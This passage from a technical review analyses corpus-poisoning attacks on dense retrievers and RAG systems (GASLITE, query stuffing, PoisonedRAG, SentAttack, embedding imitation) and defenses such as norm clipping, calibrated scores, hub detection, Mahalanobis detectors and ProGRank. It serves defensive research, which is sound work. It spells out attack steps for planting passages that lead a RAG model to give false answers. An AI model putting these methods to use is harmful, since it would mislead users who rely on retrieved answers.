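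Better retrieval also led to better answers in most cases. Feng and Watanabe connected the Contriever models to Flan-T5-Large, a language model, and counted how often the system gave exactly the expected answer:

| Questions | Both normalized | Passages only | Neither | Queries only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 23.0% | 22.8% | 24.5% | 26.1% |
| HotpotQA | 27.2% | 31.5% | 32.9% | 32.7% |
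| TriviaQA | 32.3% | 37.7% | 39.0% | 40.2% |

With Contriever, normalizing only the passages recovers at least three quarters of the gap between cosine similarity and the dot product on HotpotQA and TriviaQA, but none of it on Natural Questions. Protecting Contriever against large norms therefore still lowers retrieval quality, by an amount that depends on the questions users ask.

Retraining is also more work, because the new model has to embed the whole corpus again, whereas an operator can clip or normalize stored embeddings in place. For someone who has to keep an existing Contriever index, a clipping limit of about 1.75 looks better than full normalization. In Zhong and colleagues' test, it preserved 3.6 more points of accuracy, and the same planted passages were retrieved for only 0.6% of queries.

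## Attacks that work within a norm limit

Most of the trials in the previous section used passages from attackers who hadn't planned for a norm limit. An attacker who expects one can instead look for text whose embedding points in a direction closer to the target queries. How well this works depends mainly on how varied those queries are. So far, norm limits have hindered attackers very little when they know the exact query, and most when they want their passage retrieved for all users.

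### Penalizing large norms during the search

Ben-Tov and Sharif adapted GASLITE to the norm filter by adding a penalty for large norms to the attack's objective. In the previous section's filter trial on Contriever-MS, the passages made with this penalty that passed the filter reached the top 10 for 9.6% of held-out queries, compared with about 0% for earlier attacks.

GASLITE reaches 99.9% of concept queries on this model without the penalty or the filter, so the penalty and the filter together removed about nine tenths of its success. Some of the loss came from weaker passages and some from passages that the filter still caught. These two causes are hard to separate because the paper gives the penalized attack's success before filtering only in a chart. According to an earlier draft, the penalty mostly failed to produce small norms. When Ben-Tov and Sharif tried different weights for the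 penalty, success fell sharply once norms dropped below 2, which is close to the largest norm of an ordinary passage on Contriever-MS.

With dot-product scoring, a larger norm can make up for a lower cosine. A passage with norm 4 and a cosine of 0.5 with a query scores the same as one with norm 2 and a cosine of 1. No wording can give a passage a high average cosine with a varied set of queries.

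Still, 9.6% probably underestimates what an attacker could achieve. The penalty keeps pushing the norm down after a passage is below the filter's threshold, where a further reduction doesn't help the attacker and may worsen the embedding's direction. An attacker could instead discard every candidate passage above the threshold and maximize the score as usual among the rest. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested the norm penalty on only one model and present their adaptive attacks as a starting point for further work.

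### One known query

The Contriever-MS example from the section on measured norms shows how much room a norm limit leaves when the attacker knows the query. The query "Hopalong Cassidy's horse's name" has norm 1.53, and the best genuine passage scores 1.97. If the attacker's passage has norm 2, it outranks the genuine one when

$$2 \times 1.53 \times \cos\theta > 1.97$$

This requires a cosine of about 0.64.

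GASLITE gets well above that on retrievers that rank by cosine alone. On the five cosine models, it always ranked first, and its average cosine with the 50 known queries ranged from 0.83 to 0.97. On three newer cosine models, it reached the top 10 for every query and ranked first for 96% of queries on both Stella and the small Qwen3 embedding model, and for 100% on GTE-ModernBERT.

These cosines are higher than those of genuine passages. For the Hopalong Cassidy query on E5, the best genuine passage has a cosine of 0.905, or about 25 degrees, while GASLITE's passage has 0.976, or about 13 degrees. The attacker's passage only has to resemble the question, while the genuine one also contains the answer (the horse was called Topper) and details about the ranch where he was found and the actor's wife, who named him.

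Even optimization is often unnecessary. Query stuffing, which only appends a copy of the query to the attacker's message, had these results:

| Cosine retriever | Copied query in top 10 | Copied query ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MiniLM | 33% | 10% |
| aMPNet | 33% | 6% |
| GTR-T5 | 57% | 29% |
| E5 | 59% | 27% |
| Arctic | 90% | 84% |
| GTE-ModernBERT | 47% | 16% |
| Stella | 80% | 38% |
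| Qwen3 | 100% | 98% |

On Qwen3, the copied query ranked first slightly more often than GASLITE's passages did.

Copying the query into a passage brings the direction of the passage's embedding closer to the query's, and normalization doesn't change that direction. A passage that gives a false answer also ends up close to the query, because retrievers learn to place answers near their questions and a false answer can differ from a true one by a single name. Neither kind of passage needs an embedding with an unusual norm.

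The results for PoisonedRAG in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* fit this explanation. In the simpler version of the attack, the attacker has no access to the retriever and joins a copy of the question to text that supports a false answer. Under cosine similarity, these passages filled 96% of the top five places on Natural Questions, and the system gave the false answer to 62% of the questions. A second version uses the retriever's weights to optimize the part of the passage meant to get it retrieved, but it also filled 96% of the places, and the system gave the false answer to 64% of the questions.

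Competition from other close matches weakened the attack. On the expanded corpus, which had five extra correct passages per question, the simpler version's share of the top five fell to 48%. In a larger expansion, it fell to 19%.

Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SentAttack*, describe a more elaborate single-query attack whose objective doesn't reward large norms either. The attacker needs no access to the retriever's weights, but must be able to send it queries and see the ranked results. The attack has four steps:

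1. The attacker sends many queries to the system and trains a substitute retriever on the rankings that come back.
2. For the target query, the attacker submits the top results as new queries, collecting a wider set of related documents.
3. The attacker clusters these documents by their embeddings and appends a representative one to the document that is to be promoted.
4. Using the substitute's gradients, the attacker replaces words with synonyms to bring the combined text closer to both the query and the representative document.

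The last step measures closeness to the query by cosine, which ignores the norm. It measures closeness to the representative document by squared Euclidean distance, which is smallest when the two embeddings also have the same norm. The search therefore tends to keep the norm near that of a genuine document. The method should carry over to normalized embeddings, although Wei and colleagues did not design it specifically for them, and they train the substitute with a dot product. They report that the method outperforms earlier attacks, especially for documents that start far down the ranking.

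### One concept

An attacker who targets a concept doesn't know the exact queries and has to reach many of them with a few passages. A norm limit can matter here, but cosine retrievers remain vulnerable. These are GASLITE's average success rates over eight concepts, measured on held-out queries with k at 10:

| Cosine retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arctic | 51.4% | 79.0% |
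| E5 | 42.6% | 70.4% |
| GTR-T5 | 17.0% | 45.0% |
| MiniLM | 12.4% | 37.9% |
| aMPNet | 5.0% | 26.5% |

Additional passages help most on the retrievers that are hardest to attack. Using ten passages instead of one multiplies the success rate by about five on aMPNet but only by about 1.5 on Arctic, where one passage already reaches half the queries. The differences between the models seem related to how widely their embeddings are spread, which the next section covers.

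Success rates on the newer cosine models are in the same range. With ten passages, GASLITE succeeded on 53.5% of queries on GTE-ModernBERT, 43.0% on Qwen3 and 20.3% on Stella. These figures are averages across concepts, and success varied widely between concepts. On Qwen3, it was 74% for Harry Potter queries and 26% for iPhone queries.

Part of this success comes from popular queries, such as the price of an iPhone, that closely resemble queries in the attacker's sample. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore repeated the test with only the 30% of held-out queries least similar to the sample. Success fell from 64% to 57% for iPhones and from 72% to 59% for mortgages, so most of the success does not depend on near-duplicates.

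Copying or answering the queries works much less well when the target is a concept than when it is a single query. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared three ways of writing ten passages to attack E5. One copied sample queries. Another used a language model to summarize the passages that ranked first for the sample queries, which required access to the corpus.

| Added text | Mortgage queries | Harry Potter queries |
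| --- | --- | --- |
| Copied sample queries | 1% | 5% |
| Summaries of top-ranked passages | 2% | 18% |
| GASLITE | 72% | 81% |

A passage that copies one query is close to that query, but benign passages are usually closer to other queries on the same subject. GASLITE instead optimizes a passage to be close to the centre of the whole group of queries.

An operator of a cosine retriever might still filter out the resulting gibberish by perplexity. On E5, the more natural variants of GASLITE mentioned earlier, and one that optimizes only ten tokens, kept most of their success after such filtering, according to the published paper. In the earlier draft, the perplexity penalty reduced success by about half. A fluency requirement therefore makes the attack less successful, but in these tests it had a much smaller effect than the norm penalty had on Contriever-MS.

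A norm limit weakens a concept attack more when the attack relies more on norms. On Contriever-MS, success fell from 99.9% to 9.6% in the one adaptive test. On ANCE and mMPNet, GASLITE reached 61.0% and 55.6% of queries with ten passages, even though both models keep norms within a narrow or limited range. A limit near the largest norm among legitimate passages would probably make little difference on those two dot-product retrievers.

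### All queries

Reaching a wide range of unknown queries is much harder. With 100 passages, GASLITE reached the top 10 for 18.6% of MS MARCO's test queries on Arctic, 9.5% on E5, and less than 1% on MiniLM and aMPNet. On Contriever, where it can also exploit norms, the figure was 93.6%.

These low rates on cosine models may occur because no set of 100 directions is close enough to most queries, or because the attacker can't find text whose embeddings point in suitable directions. Ben-Tov and Sharif's simulated centroid attack, which they call "perfect", helps distinguish these explanations. They placed the centroids of 100 groups of sample queries directly in the index and counted how many test queries had one of these vectors in the top 10.

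| Retriever | Scoring rule | GASLITE | Perfect attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arctic | Cosine | 18.6% | 81.1% |
| E5 | Cosine | 9.5% | 47.1% |
| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 3.4% | 11.5% |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| aMPNet | Cosine | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Contriever | Dot product | 93.6% | 96.1% |
| Contriever-MS | Dot product | 53.9% | 62.0% |
| ANCE | Dot product | 12.9% | 39.0% |
| mMPNet | Dot product | 5.7% | 18.5% |

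On MiniLM and aMPNet, the centroids reach only about 1% of queries, so a better method of searching for text would gain little unless the attacker also used many more passages or grouped the queries better. On Arctic and E5, GASLITE achieves only about a fifth of what the centroids do. The difficulty of finding the right text is the main protection for these models, and better search methods could weaken it.

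The rates also depend on the dataset. On Natural Questions, GASLITE reached 45.4% of queries on E5 with 100 passages, compared with 85.1% for the perfect attack. The figures for MiniLM were still low, at 3.7% and 5.1%. A passage that misses the top 10 may still rank fairly close to it. On MS MARCO, GASLITE reached the top 100 for 56.0% of queries on E5 and 58.0% on Arctic, which matters in systems that retrieve a long list and rerank it with a second model.

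### What the perfect attack implies for norm limits

On dot-product models, the perfect attack also simulates an attacker who stays within a norm limit, because its vectors have norms at the 99th percentile of ordinary passages. On Contriever, the attack reaches 96.1% of the queries with 100 such vectors.

This seriously qualifies the clipping results. Zhong and colleagues probably optimized their passages for the unclipped dot product, and with clipping those passages reached at most 7.2% of queries on Contriever. The simulation suggests that far more effective directions exist. If so, clipping works on Contriever because attackers have trouble writing text whose embeddings point in those directions, or because they haven't tried hard enough. The comparison is loose, since the two experiments use different corpora, numbers of passages and values of k. A passage with a norm at the 99th percentile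 also keeps an advantage over most honest passages, and full normalization would remove that advantage.

The same reasoning applies to the norm-penalized attack. On Contriever-MS, 100 vectors with ordinary norms reach 62.0% of completely varied queries, and queries about a single concept should be easier to cover. The attack's 9.6% success rate with ten passages is therefore more likely due to the limits of the text search than to those of the geometry.

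Despite its name, the perfect attack is not a strict upper bound, because a passage in the direction with the highest average score doesn't always reach the top 10 for the most queries. Suppose three queries lie at 0, 10 and 100 degrees in a plane, and a passage needs a cosine of at least 0.9, or an angle of at most about 26 degrees, to reach the top 10 for a query. A passage in the direction of their centroid, at about 33 degrees, reaches the top 10 only for the query at 10 degrees. A passage at 5 degrees has a lower average cosine but reaches the top 10 for the queries at 0 and 10 degrees.

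The simulation may underestimate what attacks can achieve in practice. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that a greedy grouping method did slightly better than k-means in some tests with few passages, and on dot-product models, real passages can exceed the norm that the simulation allows. The simulation may also overestimate what attacks can achieve, because there may be no text with the centroid's embedding.

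### Imitating an existing passage

An attacker can also avoid unusual norms by copying the embedding of a passage already in the corpus. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack of this kind that needs no sample of queries.

The attacker first trains a model to recover a document's tokens from the retriever's token vectors. The attacker then trains a small network to change the vectors of one chosen document, keeping them close to the originals while making the recovered tokens as different as possible from the original tokens. The result is a nonsensical text that the retriever should treat much like the original document.

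If the two final embeddings, a and b, are close, their norms must be close too, and so must their scores for any query q:

$$\big|\,\lVert a\rVert - \lVert b\rVert\,\big| \le \lVert a-b\rVert, \qquad |q\cdot a - q\cdot b| \le \lVert q\rVert\,\lVert a-b\rVert$$

If two embeddings are 0.1 apart, their norms differ by at most 0.1, and so do their dot products with a query of norm 1. A norm filter that accepts the original will also accept the imitation, unless the original is very near the threshold. Clipping and normalization don't help, because they treat the two embeddings almost identically. In practice the match is less exact, because the attacker has to turn the altered vectors into actual tokens, and the retriever computes a new embedding from those tokens.

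Li, Lupart and colleagues use the method to imitate either the top document of a ranking, without knowing the query that produced it, or the most central documents in the corpus, which they assume appear in the results of many queries. Their targets include E5, which scores by cosine similarity. They report that the attack performs about as well as HotFlip-based methods when the attacker has the retriever's weights, takes less than two minutes per document and produces text with lower perplexity.

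The attacker must be able to read the documents they imitate, which GASLITE doesn't require. The imitation also carries no message. Li, Lupart and colleagues count the attack as a success when a user opens a highly ranked document and finds it useless, so the attack suits someone who wants to degrade a search engine better than someone who wants to promote a product or spread a claim. Adding a fixed message would probably move the embedding away from the original document's, and the attacker would have to compensate with the remaining text.

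## Calibrated scores and the spread of embeddings

Even under a norm limit, an attacker can still choose an embedding's direction, and some directions are fairly close to many queries. A calibrated score corrects for both large norms and these directions by measuring how much better a passage matches the current query than it matches queries in general.

### Scoring a passage against its own average

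The operator first collects a set of reference queries, ideally a sample of what users really ask. For each passage p, the system computes the dot product with every reference query, then stores the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of those scores. When a user's query q arrives, the system subtracts the passage's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

$$z(q,p) = \frac{q\cdot p - \mu_p}{\sigma_p}$$

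A calibrated score of 3 means that the passage scores three standard deviations higher on this query than on an average one.

If an attacker multiplies the passage's embedding by a positive constant t, all three quantities grow by the same factor, which cancels:

$$\frac{t\,(q\cdot p) - t\,\mu_p}{t\,\sigma_p} = z(q,p)$$

The division is essential here. Subtracting the mean alone would leave t(q·p − μ), which still grows with the norm.

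Suppose a user asks about mortgages, and three passages have the following (invented) scores:

| Passage | Dot product with the query | Mean on reference queries | Standard deviation | Calibrated score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted, matches everything | 4.2 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Planted, matches mortgage queries | 2.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| Honest mortgage guide | 2.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

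The passage that matches everything ranks first under the dot product and last after calibration. Doubling its norm would change its row to 8.4, 8.0 and 0.8 and leave its calibrated score at 0.5. But the planted mortgage passage outranks the honest guide under both rules, and calibration moves it up to first place.

The same thing happens whatever the numbers are, because a passage's calibrated scores on the reference queries always average zero. Cantelli's inequality then implies that a passage can score c or more on at most a fraction 1/(1 + c²) of those queries. A passage that needs a calibrated score of 3 to enter the results can do so for at most 10% of the reference queries, so an attacker needs at least ten passages to reach all of them.

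The bound is much looser for a narrow target. On a concept that accounts for a share f of the reference queries, a passage can score as high as

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

on every query about it. That is 1 if the concept makes up half of the queries, but about 10 if it makes up 1%. Calibration can't distinguish a planted passage on a rare subject from a good honest one, since both score highly on a few queries and poorly on the rest.

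Calibration also gives the attacker a new weakness to exploit, because a passage with an unusually small standard deviation gets a high calibrated score from a tiny advantage on the target query. If there are fewer reference queries than embedding dimensions, some directions have the same score on all of them, so their standard deviation is zero. Setting a minimum standard deviation limits this attack. However, the norm no longer cancels for passages below the minimum, so the operator should normalize the passages first.

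### Hubs and query banks

Researchers developed similar corrections for a problem that arises without an attacker. In high-dimensional spaces, a few embeddings tend to be among the nearest neighbours of unusually many queries. These embeddings, called hubs, make some items appear relevant to unrelated searches. Local scaling, one of the older remedies, adjusts the similarity between two items according to how close each is to its own neighbours.

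A later remedy, query-bank normalization, works more like the calibrated score. The operator keeps a bank of typical queries and lists the items that rank at the top for at least one of them. For each item j, the system also stores the similarities s_ij to the bank queries closest to it. When the top result for a new query is on the list, the system replaces its similarity s_j with

$$\frac{\exp(\beta s_j)}{\sum_i \exp(\beta s_{ij})}$$

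where β sets the strength of the correction. With β at 20 and ten stored similarities, an item with a similarity of 0.4 to the new query and to all ten bank queries gets a corrected score of 0.1. If its similarity to the bank queries were only 0.1, it would get about 40.

Unlike the calibrated score, this correction does not remove the norm. If dot products replace the similarities and the attacker multiplies the embedding by t, the corrected score becomes

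$$\frac{1}{\sum_i \exp\big(\beta t\,(s_{ij}-s_j)\big)}$$

As t grows, the calibrated score falls to zero if any query in the bank matches the item better than the new query does. If no bank query matches it as well, the score grows without limit. A large norm would therefore help a planted passage on exactly the subjects the bank doesn't cover. Operators should normalize embeddings before applying the correction.

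### Adversarial hubs

Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, tested query-bank normalization against hubs created by an attacker. They worked with images and sound instead of text and ranked results by cosine similarity, so norms played no part. In their main experiment, users search 5,000 images, using 25,000 captions as queries. The attacker takes an ordinary image, averages the embeddings of 100 random captions, and changes the image's pixels slightly until its embedding is close to that average.

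One such image ranked first for 85.1% of the captions on average. The most common natural hub ranked first for 102 captions, or 0.4%. Using more than 100 captions to create the image hardly improved the result.

They also made hubs for single concepts, each defined by either a word in the caption or a cluster of similar captions. The 1,000 clusters held an average of 25 captions each. The table gives the share of targeted captions for which the hub appeared, with and without the correction.

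| Target | Ranked first, no correction | Ranked first, corrected | Top 10, no correction | Top 10, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All captions | 85.1% | 0.0% | 99.0% | 12.2% |
| Captions with a chosen word | 28.6% | 22.9% | 61.7% | 53.6% |
| One cluster of captions | 100% | 95.3% | 100% | 99.0% |

The mortgage example follows this pattern. The correction removes the universal hub from first place but barely affects hubs aimed at one cluster. It also makes the cluster hubs harder to notice, because the share of unrelated captions for which they rank first falls from 8.6% to 0.1%. None of these hubs was designed to evade the correction, so an attacker who knew about it could presumably do better.

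Without any planted image, the correction slightly raised the share of captions whose correct image ranked first, from 48.4% to 49.9%. It requires extra computation, because the system has to compare every new item with a large bank of queries before users can search for it. If the operator does this only periodically, a newly planted item goes uncorrected until the next update. With a variant that runs over 100 times faster, the universal hub ranked in the top 10 for 45.2% of captions.

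Text is harder to optimize than pixels, so hubs this strong may be harder to create in a text corpus. The failure against concept hubs should still carry over to text, because it depends on which queries a passage matches, not on how the attacker made the passage.

### Looking for items that appear too often

An operator can scan the corpus for hubs instead of correcting scores. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source scanner from Cisco. It runs up to 10,000 sample queries, half random items from the corpus and half cluster centres, and counts how often each item appears in the top 20, giving more weight to higher ranks. It then subtracts the median count and divides by the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme hubs hardly affect.

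This resembles the calibrated score, except that it compares items with one another rather than comparing a passage's match for one query with its matches for others. The scanner also checks whether an item appears for many unrelated clusters of queries and whether it still appears after small random changes to the queries.

Habler and colleagues planted hubs in three collections of about 5,000 items and counted how many were among the scanner's highest-scoring items:

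| Collection | Hubs planted | Items reviewed | Hubs found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food-101 (images) | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Food-101 (images) | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| MS-COCO (images) | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| MS-COCO (images) | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| FiQA (financial text) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

They optimized the hubs directly as unit-norm vectors, without producing any text or image. Like Ben-Tov and Sharif's centroid simulation, this lets the attacker use directions that real text might never reach. It probably also makes the hubs easier to detect, since weaker hubs appear less often.

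Hubs aimed at one domain are again hard to detect. Habler and colleagues planted ten of them alongside 15 harmless universal hubs and reviewed the ten highest-scoring items, all of which were harmless. When they restricted the sample queries to the targeted domain, the scanner found all ten planted hubs. An operator usually won't know which domain an attacker has chosen, so they would have to scan each one. In Food-101, which has 101 domains, reviewing ten items per domain could mean checking 1,010 of about 5,000 items.

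To estimate false alarms, the scanner was run on a million MS MARCO passages with nothing planted. No passage scored above 10, and the planted hubs in the other collections had scored 13 to 17, so the suggested threshold for investigation is 10.

That comparison may be unsound because the collections differ so much in size. If the audit also used 10,000 queries, those queries filled 200,000 places in the results, and at least 800,000 of the million passages never appeared. The median count and the median absolute deviation would then both be zero, and the scanner would have to divide by something else. In a collection of 5,000 items, the same queries give each item 40 appearances on average. Planting hubs among the million passages would test whether 10 is a good threshold there.

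Habler and colleagues do not study attackers who try to evade the scanner, leaving that to future work. In a post announcing the tool, Chang, Habler and Narajala recommend checking flagged documents for malicious content. That seems sensible, because legitimate popular passages can also be hubs.

### Detecting unusual directions

A planted passage may also stand out by where its embedding lies relative to those of genuine passages. In *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked medical search and then built a detector based on this idea. Their attack copies a question and appends the attacker's text. Across 225 combinations of corpus, retriever, question set and message, the planted passage reached the top two for 58% to 100% of questions.

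The detector needs an anchor set of clean documents related to the questions that the operator wants to protect. It computes the mean μ of their embeddings and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how far they vary in each direction. A new document with embedding x then gets the score

$$(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)$$

The squared Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where honest documents vary little. Suppose the anchor embeddings have a standard deviation of 2 along one axis and 0.2 along another. A document one unit from the mean scores 0.25 if it deviates along the first axis and 25 if along the second, although the Euclidean distance is the same.

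When embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, their estimated covariance matrix can be nearly impossible to invert reliably. Xian and colleagues therefore blend it with a matrix that treats all directions alike. Giving this second matrix a small weight works best, since a large weight turns the score back into ordinary Euclidean distance.

They compared the detector with a norm filter on three retrievers:

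| Retriever | Norm filter | Mahalanobis detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MedCPT (biomedical) | Under 50% | Over 98% |
| SPECTER (scientific) | Under 50% | Over 98% |
| Contriever | Over 95% | About the same as the norm filter |

The norm filter's success on Contriever is surprising because these attackers copied questions and did not optimize any text. Xian and colleagues suggest that longer texts have larger norms on Contriever, whereas averaging unrelated token vectors would give longer texts smaller norms. If the pattern they suggest holds generally, text length can't explain why Li and colleagues' short optimized passages had such large norms.

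Their published similarities imply that the medical questions have average norms of roughly 1.9 to 3.4 on Contriever, while the clean passages those questions retrieve have norms of about 1.5 to 1.6. Xian and colleagues found that appending unrelated text moves a question's embedding roughly at right angles to its original direction, which can't shorten it. A passage that copies one of these questions should therefore have a larger norm than the clean passages it competes with. So copying a query can sometimes give an attacker a larger norm as well as a good direction, at least on Contriever with long technical questions.

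Xian and colleagues set the detection threshold at the 95th percentile of the anchor documents' scores, so the detector flags about 5% of clean documents even if they resemble the anchors perfectly. In their textbook corpus of 126,000 passages, that would be about 6,300 false alarms. Documents on other subjects could deviate more from the anchors. This happened with the DRS detector, and Kumar and Sahaym found that its false-positive rate was ten times its target.

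They report no test against an attacker who knows about the detector. The imitation attack from the previous section would be a natural one to test, because a passage whose embedding nearly matches a legitimate document's would get nearly the same score.

### Reranking by stability

Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, take a different approach and test how stable each passage's score is. They expect optimized text to depend heavily on a few tokens or features, so that its behaviour changes sharply when those go missing. Their method has four steps:

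1. For each candidate passage, the system randomly disables some tokens and parts of the encoder, typically 20 times.
2. Each time, it computes the gradient of the cosine score with respect to a small set of the retriever's weights.
3. It calculates one penalty for gradients that point in different directions from run to run, and another for gradients that stray far from their average.
4. It subtracts the penalties from the original score and ranks the candidates again.

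The defended score is

$$\tilde{s} = s - w\,(P_{\text{dispersion}} + P_{\text{consistency}}), \qquad w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-m)}}$$

where s is the cosine similarity and m is a high quantile of the candidates' similarities. The method normalizes both embeddings before it computes s, so an attacker gains nothing from a large norm in that term.

Yin and colleagues intend the weight w to be near 1 for passages with high similarity and near 0 for the rest, but cosine similarities are too close together for it to vary that much. A passage whose similarity is 0.2 above m has a weight of 0.55, and one 0.2 below has 0.45, so all candidates receive roughly half of their penalties. The dispersion penalty alone can approach 6, far more than any difference between two cosines, so stability could easily outweigh similarity in the final ranking.

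The retrieval results suggest that it does. Each query had 50 clean candidates plus the planted passages. On Natural Questions and MS MARCO, a planted passage appeared in the top 50 for only about 30% of queries. For the rest, every planted passage ranked below all 50 clean candidates, including some that were presumably poor matches.

This demotion was very effective at protecting the final answers. A language model judged how often the system gave the attacker's answer, averaged over three attacks:

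| Dataset | No defense | ProGRank | ProGRank, attacks designed to evade it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 91.2% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Natural Questions | 75.6% | 0.0% | 3.4% |
| MS MARCO | 89.1% | 0.0% | 1.9% |

As the last column shows, ProGRank is the only defense in this section with a published adaptive test, and it performed well in that test. However, the experiments used only 100 queries per dataset and small pools of candidates. In a larger pool, a ranking that favours stability over similarity could promote more irrelevant passages.

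Even without an attack, answer quality on HotpotQA fell from 0.440 to 0.304 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. It also fell slightly on MS MARCO but improved on Natural Questions. ProGRank took 4.7 seconds per query on average, compared with 0.9 seconds for GRADA, a reranking defense that let through 3% to 8% of the attacks by the same measure.

### Why concentrated embeddings may help attackers

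These defenses work on an existing embedding space, but some spaces seem easier to attack than others. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that vulnerability correlates with anisotropy, the clustering of embeddings that gives even unrelated texts a high cosine similarity. This may be why E5 is easier to attack than MiniLM.

High similarity between unrelated texts raises the scores of unpoisoned passages too, so it doesn't explain this by itself. The explanation depends on how much more it raises the score of a passage at the centre of the embeddings.

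Suppose every embedding has norm 1 and combines a direction that all texts share with a part specific to that text, at right angles to the shared direction. If two unrelated texts have a cosine of ρ, then a passage pointing exactly in the shared direction has a cosine of √ρ with every query, which is always higher than ρ. An honest passage scores

$$\rho + (1-\rho)\,s$$

where s is the cosine between its specific part and the query's. The central passage outranks it whenever

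$$s < \frac{\sqrt{\rho}}{1+\sqrt{\rho}}$$

When ρ rises from 0.05 to 0.8, the specific match an honest passage must exceed to outrank a central passage rises from 0.18 to 0.47. Concentration therefore helps a central passage outrank more of the honest ones, although the threshold never exceeds 0.5. For a given cutoff, concentration doesn't change the size of the cap that one passage can cover under cosine similarity, but it puts more queries inside that cap.

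This model is simplified, but it fits a measurement by Zhang and colleagues. On ImageBind, which they used in their main experiment, two random captions have an average cosine of 0.219. The formula therefore predicts an average cosine of √0.219, or 0.47, between the captions and their centre, and the measured value is 0.454. Images have an average cosine of only 0.311 with their own captions, while the attacker's images reached 0.392 with captions in general.

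Part of that advantage is specific to searching images with text. A random image has an average cosine of just 0.014 with captions, so clean images don't share the captions' common direction. When Zhang and colleagues searched images with images, clean images did share the queries' common direction, and the hub ranked first for only 5.5% of queries. It still reached the top 10 for 87.7% of them, but the gallery had only 200 images. Text retrieval is probably closer to image-to-image search, since queries and passages are both text.

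The formula also assumes that specific matches are equally strong in both spaces. A concentrated model might match questions to their answers more precisely, which would make its centre no more dangerous than in a more spread-out one.

Ben-Tov and Sharif's correlation can't settle this, because it covers only nine models. With nine independent models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level, and with only the five cosine models, about 0.88. The models also aren't independent, and they differ in many ways besides concentration.

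Changing how concentrated a single model's embeddings are is a better test. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* reports that extra training to spread embeddings more evenly across directions reduced their average cosine similarity but did not consistently improve robustness. Across existing models, average cosine similarity was the clearest predictor of how badly typos and other surface changes to a query hurt retrieval. The paper concludes that this measure is more useful for diagnosing a model than as a training target.

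The link the paper found concerns changes to queries, so it is only indirect evidence about poisoning. A passage at the centre of all queries should lose some of its advantage if those queries spread out. The spread should weaken an attack on one concept less, because a useful retriever must still place queries about the same subject near one another, and their centre remains a good target.

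## Scoring rules in deployed search and RAG systems

An attacker gains from a large norm only when the embedding model produces vectors of different lengths and the search software ranks them by dot product. None of the defaults described below meets both conditions. Systems usually meet both because someone chose the dot product, often for a sensible reason, or changed the embedding model without changing the search code.

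### What embedding models return

According to OpenAI's *Embeddings FAQ*, as of July 2026, the company's service returns embeddings of length 1 by default, even when a developer uses the `dimensions` setting to request fewer numbers per embedding. With vectors of this length, the choice of scoring rule makes no difference to an attacker.

If a developer truncates unit-length vectors after receiving them, their norms are no longer guaranteed to be 1. A vector that keeps 81% of its squared length has a norm of 0.9, and other passages may keep more or less. The attacker's possible gain is still small, because no truncated vector can have a norm above 1. Against an honest passage with norm 0.9, the largest possible advantage from norm is a factor of 1.11.

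Other services may not normalize their embeddings. Even open models meant for cosine similarity may leave normalization to the search software, so their raw vectors can differ in length. Measuring the norms is safer than assuming that a "cosine model" returns normalized vectors.

### What the search software does with the vectors

Elasticsearch and Qdrant are search systems that can store embeddings, pgvector adds vector search to the Postgres database, and Faiss is a library that many developers build into their own systems. The table is based on Elastic's *Dense vector field type* (which covers Elasticsearch 9.6), Qdrant's documentation from August 2026, the pgvector 0.8.2 manual, and the Faiss wiki page *MetricType and distances* (last edited in January 2023).

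| Software | Where the operator sets the rule | Cosine similarity | Dot product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elasticsearch | Per field, with cosine as the default | Normalizes vectors automatically | `dot_product` requires unit vectors; `max_inner_product` accepts any vectors and uses their norms |
| Qdrant | Per collection | Normalizes vectors on upload | Uses norms |
| pgvector | In each query | Ignores norms | Uses norms |
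| Faiss | Per index | Requires the developer to normalize vectors and use the inner product | Uses norms |

Elasticsearch uses cosine similarity by default, including for undeclared lists of 128 to 4,096 decimal numbers, which it treats as embeddings. Its `dot_product` option is a faster way to compute cosine similarity on vectors that already have norm 1, so it also prevents large norms from raising a document's score. An operator who wants norms to affect scores has to choose `max_inner_product`.

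The unit-length rule applies to floating-point vectors. For vectors whose components are stored as single bytes, Elastic requires only that all vectors have the same length and warns that results will otherwise be inaccurate. The warning suggests that the software doesn't check their lengths, so norms could affect the scores of byte vectors even under `dot_product`.

Faiss has no cosine setting. Its *File MetricType.h* lists the inner product, Euclidean distance and several rarer metrics. A developer who wants cosine similarity has to normalize the vectors in their own code, and the index doesn't check that they have done so.

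CockroachDB, a distributed database, uses Euclidean distance for its vector indexes unless the operator specifies another rule, according to Cockroach Labs' documentation of September 2026. A large norm normally hurts an attacker under Euclidean distance, but as noted earlier, this may not hold when queries have much larger norms than the passages.

In March 2026, Zilliz told users of Zilliz Cloud, a hosted version of the Milvus database, that they must normalize their embeddings before using the inner product. But on the same page, it recommended the inner product for data that isn't normalized and for users who care about magnitude. Normalizing removes the attacker's norm advantage, so an operator who follows only the second recommendation leaves that advantage in place.

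### How norms come back into the ranking

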